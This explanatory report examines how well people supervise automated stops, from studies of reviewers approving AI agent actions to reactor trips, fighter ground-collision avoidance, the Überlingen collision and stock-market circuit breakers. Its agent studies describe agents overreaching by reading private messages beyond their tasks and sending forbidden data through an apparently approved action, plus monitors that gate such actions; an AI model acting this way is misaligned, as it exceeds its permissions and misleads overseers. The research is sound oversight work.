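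The two sets of results are compatible. Participants who appreciated algorithms mostly had not seen them fail, and were using the advice to adjust their own answers. Those who showed aversion had seen errors and were deciding whether to hand over the whole forecast. People also seem more willing to choose an algorithm over a stranger's judgement than over their own. If this explanation is right, staff may accept a bank's new detector fairly readily until its first embarrassing false stop, and experienced analysts' trust will probably be the hardest to regain. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

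Professionals can also rely too little on good recommendations and too much on bad ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. The EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission unit, reported that these overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, and later added (2025) that they were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. Raising or lowering their overall trust in the AI would not have fixed this, because they needed to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

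### Whether people and AI do better together

Approval by an analyst is meant to combine the strengths of people and machines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that combinations usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The average difference was −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Combinations did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

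That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

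Results varied widely between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this correlation. The bank could divide the work by letting the software decide whether to isolate the server while analysts investigate and reconnect it. These averages give the least support to having both judge the same alarm.

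### Approving the actions of AI agents

Several experiments from 2026 had people oversee AI agents. In one, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds used an agent that handled a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the tasks required. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. When a language model reviewed the actions first and referred only ten to people, including all seven that overreached, people blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreach.

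Other participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the agent's overreach. Most of their rules were "ask", and they approved two thirds of the overreach the agent asked about. Participants under all three arrangements reported a high degree of control. The figures probably exaggerate how badly participants did, because some of the overreach was fairly harmless. Most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight, for example.

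*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with requests that were harder to judge. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data that the user had said not to share. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 43.3 per cent when shown the exact details of the action, and 32.5 per cent when also shown the user's instructions and a full log.

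A display that also stated the combined consequence reduced unsafe approvals to 24.2 per cent. This last improvement is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 85.8 per cent with the fullest display.

If the bank's analysts did no better than volunteers with the ordinary prompt, they would reject 45 per cent of mistaken isolations instead of 90 per cent. Automatic isolation would then be cheaper whenever a false stop cost less than about $3.1m, double the earlier threshold. Trained analysts ought to do better, but a bank that has never measured their performance doesn't know by how much.

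Hossain and colleagues also tested a gate that blocked actions automatically if its monitor judged them unsafe or lacked the evidence to tell. Unsafe actions went ahead in 52 of 120 attacks on one agent without the gate, and in 6 with it. For another agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed about 100 legitimate tasks without the gate and four fewer with it. When the monitor received incomplete records, the gate blocked much more legitimate work.

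People are also poor judges of when they have checked enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults caused tests to fail, while others, the silent faults, passed every test supplied. The programmers knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skilled Python programmers found more faults than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

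The programmers were more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught half of the silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with how reviewers behave at work over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their detailed comments fell by 22 per cent. Better code could explain part of the rise, but approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

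People can approve fewer automated actions and still supervise the system. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) reports that, in usage data, experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They had in effect moved from approving actions (human-in-the-loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (human-on-the-loop).

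### Tests of review designs

Some of these problems come from the way firms set up the review. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people over-rely on the AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. This also keeps their judgement independent, which is what makes a second opinion useful. But the reviewer then has to investigate each case from scratch, so the method is better suited to a single disruptive action, such as isolating a payment server during business hours, than to blocking thousands of logins.

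Explanations do not reliably improve people's oversight of AI. *Trusting the Tool* indicates that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, the 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

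Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI system's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make the joint decisions more accurate. Low confidence scores can't improve decisions much when the person is no better than the system on those cases. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring tools in which separate ratings on several factors worked better than one overall score, and reminding users that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help.

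The 2018 forecasting experiments showed that people are more willing to use an output when they can adjust it. That doesn't mean their adjustments make it more accurate, and an analyst who routinely narrows justified isolations could make them less effective.

Seeded test cases are known errors slipped into the normal work because real ones are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Seeding makes errors more common and lets an organisation measure how many its reviewers catch. In the coding experiment, vigilance faded after one correct task, so occasional tests may not keep reviewers alert for long. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A bank could reduce that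 risk by telling analysts afterwards which errors were tests.

Much less direct evidence supports time-limited vetoes. They raise concern because stopping an action takes effort and letting it continue takes none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when correction took extra effort. Time pressure may worsen the problem, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that its effect seems to depend on the task.

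### How many approvals an hour are too many

Even a good design fails if reviewers have no time to use it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and their users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval and accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

If a reviewer can spend a share u of each hour on decisions, and n requests arrive in that hour, each request gets 3,600u/n seconds. Suppose u is 0.75, which leaves 15 minutes for breaks, handovers and records. At 120 requests an hour, each gets 22.5 seconds.

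The table shows how many decisions fit into those 45 minutes at different speeds. The first row uses the average from Yan's experiment, the next four use medians from Hossain and colleagues, and the last uses an assumption about the payment server.

| Type of review | Seconds per decision | Decisions per hour | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing or denying each action in an agent's day | 8 | 342 | 40% |
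| Reading an ordinary prompt | 16 | 166 | 55% |
| Reading the exact details of the action | 23 | 115 | 43% |
| Reading a full log | 39 | 70 | 33% |
| Reading the combined consequence with its evidence | 33 | 81 | 24% |
| Investigating a payment server | 300 | 9 | Not measured |

Above roughly 80 requests an hour, the reviewer doesn't have time to read the evidence at the volunteers' pace. Above nine an hour, the reviewer doesn't have time to investigate each request for five minutes, and even five minutes may be too short. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed silent faults and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed them. More time doesn't guarantee better judgement, though. Volunteers spent longer on the full log than on the combined display, but approved more unsafe requests when using the full log.

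Delays become serious well before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because requests arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, exponentially distributed review times and one reviewer, the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the average number that arrive. If the reviewer can handle nine requests an hour, the average is 20 minutes when six arrive each hour and one hour when eight do. Sending an analyst more false alarms therefore delays the response to a real attack, even if the analyst judges every alarm correctly.

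### Trained operators

Most of these participants were students, volunteers or people paid to take part, with little to lose from a mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where specialists did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies with stronger evidence used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

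Specialists are also susceptible to automation bias. BrainFacts describes a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which AI raised accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. The usual explanation is that people pay less attention when the AI is good.

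A laboratory also cannot reproduce control-room conditions. Trained operators have colleagues, procedures and simulator practice, and know how their plant normally behaves. Pilots, for instance, may come to trust automatic recovery only after years of flying with it. Jamieson and Skraaning have the same doubts about experimental data as about the levels-of-automation models, and prefer to base design principles on observation of complex work.

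These experiments could overstate or understate how well people oversee automated systems at work. A bank's analysts should be more careful than unpaid volunteers, but they also face far fewer real attacks, whereas half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe. An hour-long experiment also cannot measure attention after two uneventful years, or the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

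### Green's objection to required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and drew on this kind of evidence to argue that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring human oversight can therefore legitimise a flawed system by making it look safe, and can shift blame from the agencies and vendors that chose the system to the person who approved its output. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, before the public reviews the plan.

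The European lending and hiring results support the first half of the argument, as do Yan's, whose participants felt in control while approving much of the overreach. Financial supervisors have also begun to warn about nominal approval. But weak oversight still has some value. Yan's participants blocked more than half of the unwanted actions when they reviewed every one, and without them or some other check, all seven would have gone ahead.

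Other scholars have tried to fix human oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail, much as democracies place checks on officials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends conditions that include training overseers on cases with known errors and protecting the careers of those who override the system. These proposals answer Green only if they work, and many still need testing.

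*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell whether a system has unduly influenced an overseer when nobody knows the right answer, as with a disputed hiring decision. Such influence is easier to test for in the payment server case, because investigators can usually establish afterwards whether the malware was real. A bank can therefore meet much of Green's demand for evidence by mixing false isolations in with real ones and counting how many of the false ones its analysts reject.

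## Operating records of automatic shutdown in nuclear plants, process plants and aircraft

Engineers let machines stop dangerous processes long before psychologists measured how well people supervise automation. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake of 1872 used compressed air to hold a train's brakes off. If a hose burst or the train broke in two, the pressure fell and the brakes came on without the crew acting. Two decades later, the US Congress made power brakes compulsory on interstate railroads.

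The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, had a safety rod that dropped into the core automatically when radiation passed a set level. On 2 December, hours before the reactor first sustained a chain reaction, the rod dropped because the team had set the level too low. Fermi sent everyone to lunch and they finished the experiment that afternoon, a delay short enough to make a false stop easy to accept.

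### From sensor to control rod

A reactor's trip system continuously measures quantities such as neutron levels, coolant pressure and water level. Several sensors measure each quantity, each with its own channel that compares the reading with a fixed limit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes one common American design, in which a switch called a bistable signals two separate sets of logic circuits, or trains, when a reading crosses the limit. Each train checks whether enough channels have signalled and, if so, removes the voltage that keeps a trip breaker closed. The breaker then opens and cuts power to the control rod drives.

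In a pressurised-water reactor, the control rods hang above the core and fall into it when released. In one such design, according to Idaho National Laboratory, the nuts that grip each rod's lead screw disengage as soon as the power goes off. Boiling-water reactors insert their rods from below, using stored hydraulic pressure.

Many nuclear plants measure each quantity through four channels and trip the reactor when any two signal a trip, according to *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual for operators. One faulty sensor can then neither trip the reactor nor prevent a trip, and staff can take a channel out of service for testing and still have three left. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, describes an alternative called "one out of two taken twice" in its *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. In this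 design, four water-level switches form two pairs, and the reactor trips only if at least one switch in each pair signals.

A reactor's automatic shutdown system needs electricity to keep the control rods out, so a blown fuse or a cut cable tends to cause a trip instead of disabling the protection. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". Designers accept the false trips this produces because a reactor has a safe shutdown state.

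### Why designers do not count on the operator

Operators can trip a reactor by hand, but its designers are not allowed to rely on them to do so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan Section 7.2 Reactor Trip System* describes a system that starts the shutdown automatically. Safety analyses generally also assume that operators do nothing useful in the first minutes of an accident. The period varies by country and type of action, but 10 and 30 minutes are common. During that time, the operators have to work out from a flood of alarms what has failed, and they may get it wrong.

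The rule limits what designers can assume but doesn't restrict operators. Operators and the trip system can each shut down a reactor without the other's approval. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally of the regulator's data, lists 779 trips at US reactors between January 2011 and November 2026, of which operators started 315, or about 40 per cent.

A bank held to this standard for its payment server would have to show that it could survive the first 10 or 30 minutes of an attack without help from the on-call analyst. It could do that with automatic isolation, or with a network that keeps malware from spreading far in half an hour.

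### Trip rates since 1985

US reactors had more than 500 trips in 1985 and about 50 in the 2007 fiscal year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The rate per reactor fell from roughly five a year to one every two years. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023), prepared for the regulator, lists 46 events in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. The number of trips may be slightly lower, because one trip can appear under several kinds of fault.

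The decline was interrupted in late 2023 and early 2024, when trips increased after two years of record lows. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, reports the increase in its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, and says that it and the plants took corrective measures. NukeWorker's records show an average of 41 trips a year over the last five full years, and only 19 in 2026 by November.

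Fewer trips do not necessarily mean more accurate trip systems. Of the 41 events in 2022, 34 were what Johnson and Ma call general transients, which had no direct effect on the systems that remove heat from the core. This category includes false stops, but also turbine failures and trips that operators started by hand. Plants could have cut their totals mainly by maintaining their pumps and turbines better, so that the trip system had less to respond to. The regulator reads the long decline as a sign of far fewer safety problems in plant operations.

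Nuclear plants have strong reasons to avoid trips. Over the last five years, reactors took an average of 11 days to return to 95 per cent power after a trip. That average includes repair time, so recovery from a false trip with nothing to repair should be shorter. An unplanned trip also leads to a follow-up inspection, and a rate above three per 7,000 operating hours worsens a plant's rating with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

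This creates an awkward incentive for operators who can trip the plant by hand. Riti (2026) recalls in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that an earlier measure, which counted trips involving a loss of normal cooling, raised concerns about its possible effect on operators' decisions. Riti wrote the paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body that wants the regulator to drop the measure's successor, but the concern is reasonable because an operator who expects an inspection may hesitate to trip the plant. The prospect of an inspection does not delay an automatic trip, and the plant's licence restricts its owner's freedom to loosen the limits.

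### When the trip system fails

Redundancy does not help if one cause disables every channel. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the trip system at the Salem plant in New Jersey correctly sent a shutdown signal, but neither of the two trip breakers opened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75* attributes both failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that open the breakers. The operators tripped the reactor by hand both times, but the first time they did not realise that the automatic trip had failed, so the plant restarted with the fault still present.

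A manual trip can also fail. In June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry in Alabama pressed the buttons to shut down a boiling-water reactor running at 35 per cent power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* reports that 76 of the 185 control rods did not go fully in, because water had collected in the piping that receives the rods' hydraulic discharge, and that the operators had to try several times. The manual and automatic systems shared that piping, so having both gave no protection against this fault.

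Designers try to keep the automatic shutdown system separate from everything else, including the plant's normal controls. If both use the same sensor and it reads too low, the controls raise the power and the shutdown system does not act. Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser on reactor safety, argued for separate instruments in 1966 and 1967. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the failure of a shared system had already caused an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho in 1958. It adds that the industry played down the concern.

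### Safety instrumented systems

Refineries and chemical plants have thousands of smaller hazards, and their engineers decide case by case which ones need an automatic shutdown. The main international standard for these decisions is IEC 61511, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 2003. It covers safety instrumented systems, which consist of sensors, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve. A typical system closes the gas supply to a vessel when the pressure exceeds a set limit. It should be independent enough of the normal pressure control system that one fault does not disable both.

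The standard ties the required reliability of an automatic shutdown to the size of the hazard. A company estimates how often dangerous pressure would occur, how much harm it would do, and how far other protection, such as a relief valve, reduces the risk. The remaining risk determines the required safety integrity level. A level 1 function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times that the plant needs it, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The company must then show by calculation that its design meets the target, and keep testing it in service.

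The calculation concerns hidden failures. A pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading causes no trouble until the pressure rises, so staff may not discover the fault until the next test. If such dangerous failures occur at rate λ and the time between tests is T, the chance that a channel has failed by time t after a test is approximately λt. The average over the interval is λT/2.

If either of two channels can trip the plant, protection is lost only when both have failed. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3. If two of three channels must agree, protection is lost when any two have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times as high, or (λT)².

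Suppose λ is 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, about one dangerous failure every 57 years, and staff test the channels once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. The last column of the table also assumes, for illustration, that each channel gives a false signal once every ten years and takes a day to repair.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | With these values | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
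| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 0.00010 | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | λT | 0.018 | One in about 18,000 years |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 0.00031 | One in about 6,000 years |

Adding a second channel that can trip the plant by itself makes a missed trip about 86 times less likely, but doubles the number of false stops. If both channels have to agree, false stops almost disappear, but missed trips become twice as likely as with a single channel. With two-out-of-three voting, a missed trip is about 28 times less likely than with a single channel, and false stops are also rarer because two channels have to be wrong at once. The two extra sensors usually cost little compared with an unnecessary shutdown, so plant managers who care mostly about production and safety engineers who care mostly about missed trips can agree on this design.

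Requiring an analyst to approve every isolation is a form of two-out-of-two voting. A server is isolated only if the detector and the analyst both call for it, which reduces false stops but increases missed attacks. The reactor is closer to one-out-of-two voting, because either the operators or the automatic system can shut it down. A bank could copy this by letting the software and the analyst each isolate a server independently, but it would have more false stops.

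The figures in the table are too optimistic because they leave out common-cause failure, the kind that occurred at Salem. If 5 per cent of dangerous failures disable all the channels together, the probability of failure rises by about 0.00044 for both one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting, which is more than the original figure for either. Adding a fourth identical sensor would hardly help, but adding one of a different type from a different manufacturer might. The figures also cover only the sensors, and a valve that sticks open prevents shutdown even if every sensor works.

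Testing matters as much as redundancy. Monthly tests reduce the single channel's probability of failure from 0.0088 to 0.00073. But a test can introduce a fault, for example if a technician forgets to reconnect a sensor.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A fighter aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its automatic protection has to fly it. F-16 pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented, or focus so closely on a target that they do not notice the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for an estimated 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses.

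The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It starts a recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* adds that the system prompts the pilot to act before it takes over. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

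The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft worked to three requirements, which were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because fighter pilots often dive steeply or fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up too early could spoil an attack or even cause a crash. Pilots would probably switch it off. The system therefore waits until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so, and will sometimes act too late to prevent a crash. This loss appears to be small, since the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes.

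By May 2020 the system had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, and more than 600 aircraft carried it. The Air Force Research Laboratory later credited it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during training, and the system took over and rolled the aircraft upright, according to *Fruits of Labor* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. These totals include only successes, so they don't show how often recoveries failed or were unnecessary.

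These rescues are unusually easy to attribute to the automatic system, because an unconscious pilot in a diving aircraft would have died within seconds and the flight data record the recovery. Evidence that software prevented harm by stopping a cyberattack early is rarely as clear.

Even so, the Air Force took a long time to adopt Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research, with flight tests of the eventual F-16 system starting in 2009. In 2001, Major Aaron George, a pilot from the squadron that later tested the system, and Judson Brohmer, a photographer, died when their aircraft flew into the ground. The squadron's commander later told the Air Force Reserve Command that the system, which their aircraft lacked, could have saved them.

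Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Studying pilots' trust in the system in service avoids some of the doubts about laboratory volunteers. Most of the pilots trusted the system but kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. News of lives saved increased their trust, and they tended to blame faults on particular hardware rather than on the whole system. They also did not think an activation would damage their reputation, which removes one motive for turning the system off.

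Symbols on the pilot's display move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches. The interviews suggested that this cue could change how pilots fly, for instance by encouraging them to use it to judge how low they can go. *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (Lyons and colleagues, 2017) found that the two groups trusted the system about equally, but that novices showed more potential for complacency. Both studies relied on pilots' self-reports, so they are better evidence of acceptance than of behaviour.

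Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's own sensors and a stored map to make one brief maneuver, then returns control to the pilot. The software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

### Überlingen and conflicting instructions

A machine and a person may give opposite orders, so someone has to decide beforehand which takes precedence. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves.

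On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had limited the equipment that would have warned of the conflict in time. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

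The collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to the pilots, and TCAS did not take account of the controller's order. The documents available to the Tupolev's crew were inconsistent about which of the two should take priority. The danger was already known, because two Japan Airlines aircraft had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after a similar conflict between instructions.

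In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when it contradicts a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the risk of collision has passed. Engineers later made TCAS more reliable at reversing its instructions when one aircraft fails to comply.

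TCAS only recommends an action and has no connection to the aircraft's controls, but it has a good deal of control because the rule obliges pilots to follow it. The rule favours TCAS over the controller because TCAS coordinates both aircraft and updates its information about every second, whereas the controller at Überlingen was working with older radar data. Controllers still manage traffic over the next ten minutes because they are better placed to do so.

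The same conflict can arise at a bank if its software isolates a payment server and an analyst reconnects it without knowing why it was isolated. A rule for such cases should depend on whether the software or the person has better information at that moment, and each needs information about what the other has done.

### Conditions these systems share

All of these systems respond to a danger that instruments can measure, such as pressure, water level or distance from the ground, so engineers can set a limit in advance and explain it to a regulator. Security software cannot measure malice and has to infer it from behaviour that may be innocent. An AI system may infer malice very well, but its confidence score is still an estimate.

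For these systems, the correct response is also known in advance. Inserting the control rods is right for almost any fault that trips a reactor, and pulling up is right for almost any aircraft about to hit the ground. By contrast, isolating a payment server may be right at 3 a.m. but wrong at noon on payday. Responses that are each safe alone can also cause harm together, as when power lines and generators disconnected one after another in the 2003 North American blackout. Reliable fault detection is therefore not enough for an AI system that has to choose between several responses.

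Independence is also harder to achieve with AI. A detector may depend on logs from the computer that an attacker has taken over. Voting among three copies of one model would add little, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Unlike excess pressure in a vessel, an attacker can also study a detector for weaknesses and deliberately trigger false stops to cause harm.

Regular testing works well when the next emergency will resemble the test. A technician can apply a pressure above the limit and check that the valve closes. A bank can stage known attacks on its detector, but a new attack may look different, and any change to the model may make earlier results out of date. Even conventional digital controls are difficult to assess. In their review of operating experience at nuclear plants, Liu, Ma and Lane attribute this to limited data, inconsistent classification of failures and poorly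 modelled links between hardware and software.

Finally, these industries have kept false stops rare or harmless enough for operators and pilots to tolerate. Where attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can cause more false stops than people will tolerate.

Some security decisions are much more like a reactor trip. If a bank employee's laptop starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute, software can measure the rate, and disconnecting the laptop does little harm if the alarm is false. The bank can test this response every month with dummy files. Disconnecting the laptop automatically would require only a counter and a limit, though an AI system could help investigate the cause afterwards.

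## Operating records of automatic halts and blocks in markets and payments

US stock exchanges automatically halt trading in all shares if an index falls by a fixed percentage in a day, and have had such an arrangement since 1988. Financial institutions now also automate many smaller containment actions, such as pausing trading in a single share, rejecting an order or declining a card payment.

### Stopping the whole market

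On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that disorder and system failures had in effect caused unplanned halts in parts of the market, and that it would be far better to design coordinated halts in advance.

The exchanges responded with market-wide circuit breakers and have changed the thresholds several times since. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), in which the US markets regulator made the current rules permanent, recounts this history. The original thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent. By October 1997 the lower threshold was 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only about 4.5 per cent. On 27 October a fall of that size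 halted trading for 30 minutes, and a further fall to about 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The industry regarded these as false stops, and in 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

The new thresholds were too high to trigger a halt in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the market fell about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes. In 2012 the exchanges lowered them again and switched to the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies. The current thresholds are as follows.

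| Level | Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A central data service checks the index every second. If it has fallen 7 per cent, the service sends a breach message, and each share's listing exchange then sends a halt message for it. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges hold auctions that match waiting orders and set a price at which trading can restart. Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day.

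### The four halts of March 2020

The breakers did not operate again until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when they halted the market four times in eight trading days. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared at the SEC's request, records the timing of each halt to the second.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
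|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On each day, trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The halts worked less well in related markets. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades executed after the halts had begun. At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the index, staff halted trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

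The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices were less volatile once trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade body, reached a similarly favourable view in a study of intraday data. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked as designed and had not appeared to harm the market, but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little or no earlier trading to compare. Prices also usually settle as the morning goes on, with or without a halt, and some shares became more volatile after trading resumed.

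More data of this kind would not entirely solve the problem, because nobody can observe how a halted market would have traded that morning without the halt. The closest comparison may be 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 per cent and then partly recovered without a halt, but that day may have been milder to begin with, since the fall never reached the threshold.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

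A circuit breaker could also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt, which economists call the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling pushes the index towards the halt threshold.

Because there is no identical market without a circuit breaker to compare against, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without one. In the model, the breaker made prices much more volatile near the threshold, which made a halt more likely. According to MIT Sloan, it also generally lowered prices in the model. The researchers then examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from a halt at each point, and found the pattern the model predicted. However, the index fell by as much as 6 per cent on only five days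 in that period, all in March 2020, so the evidence from very close to the threshold comes from a single crisis.

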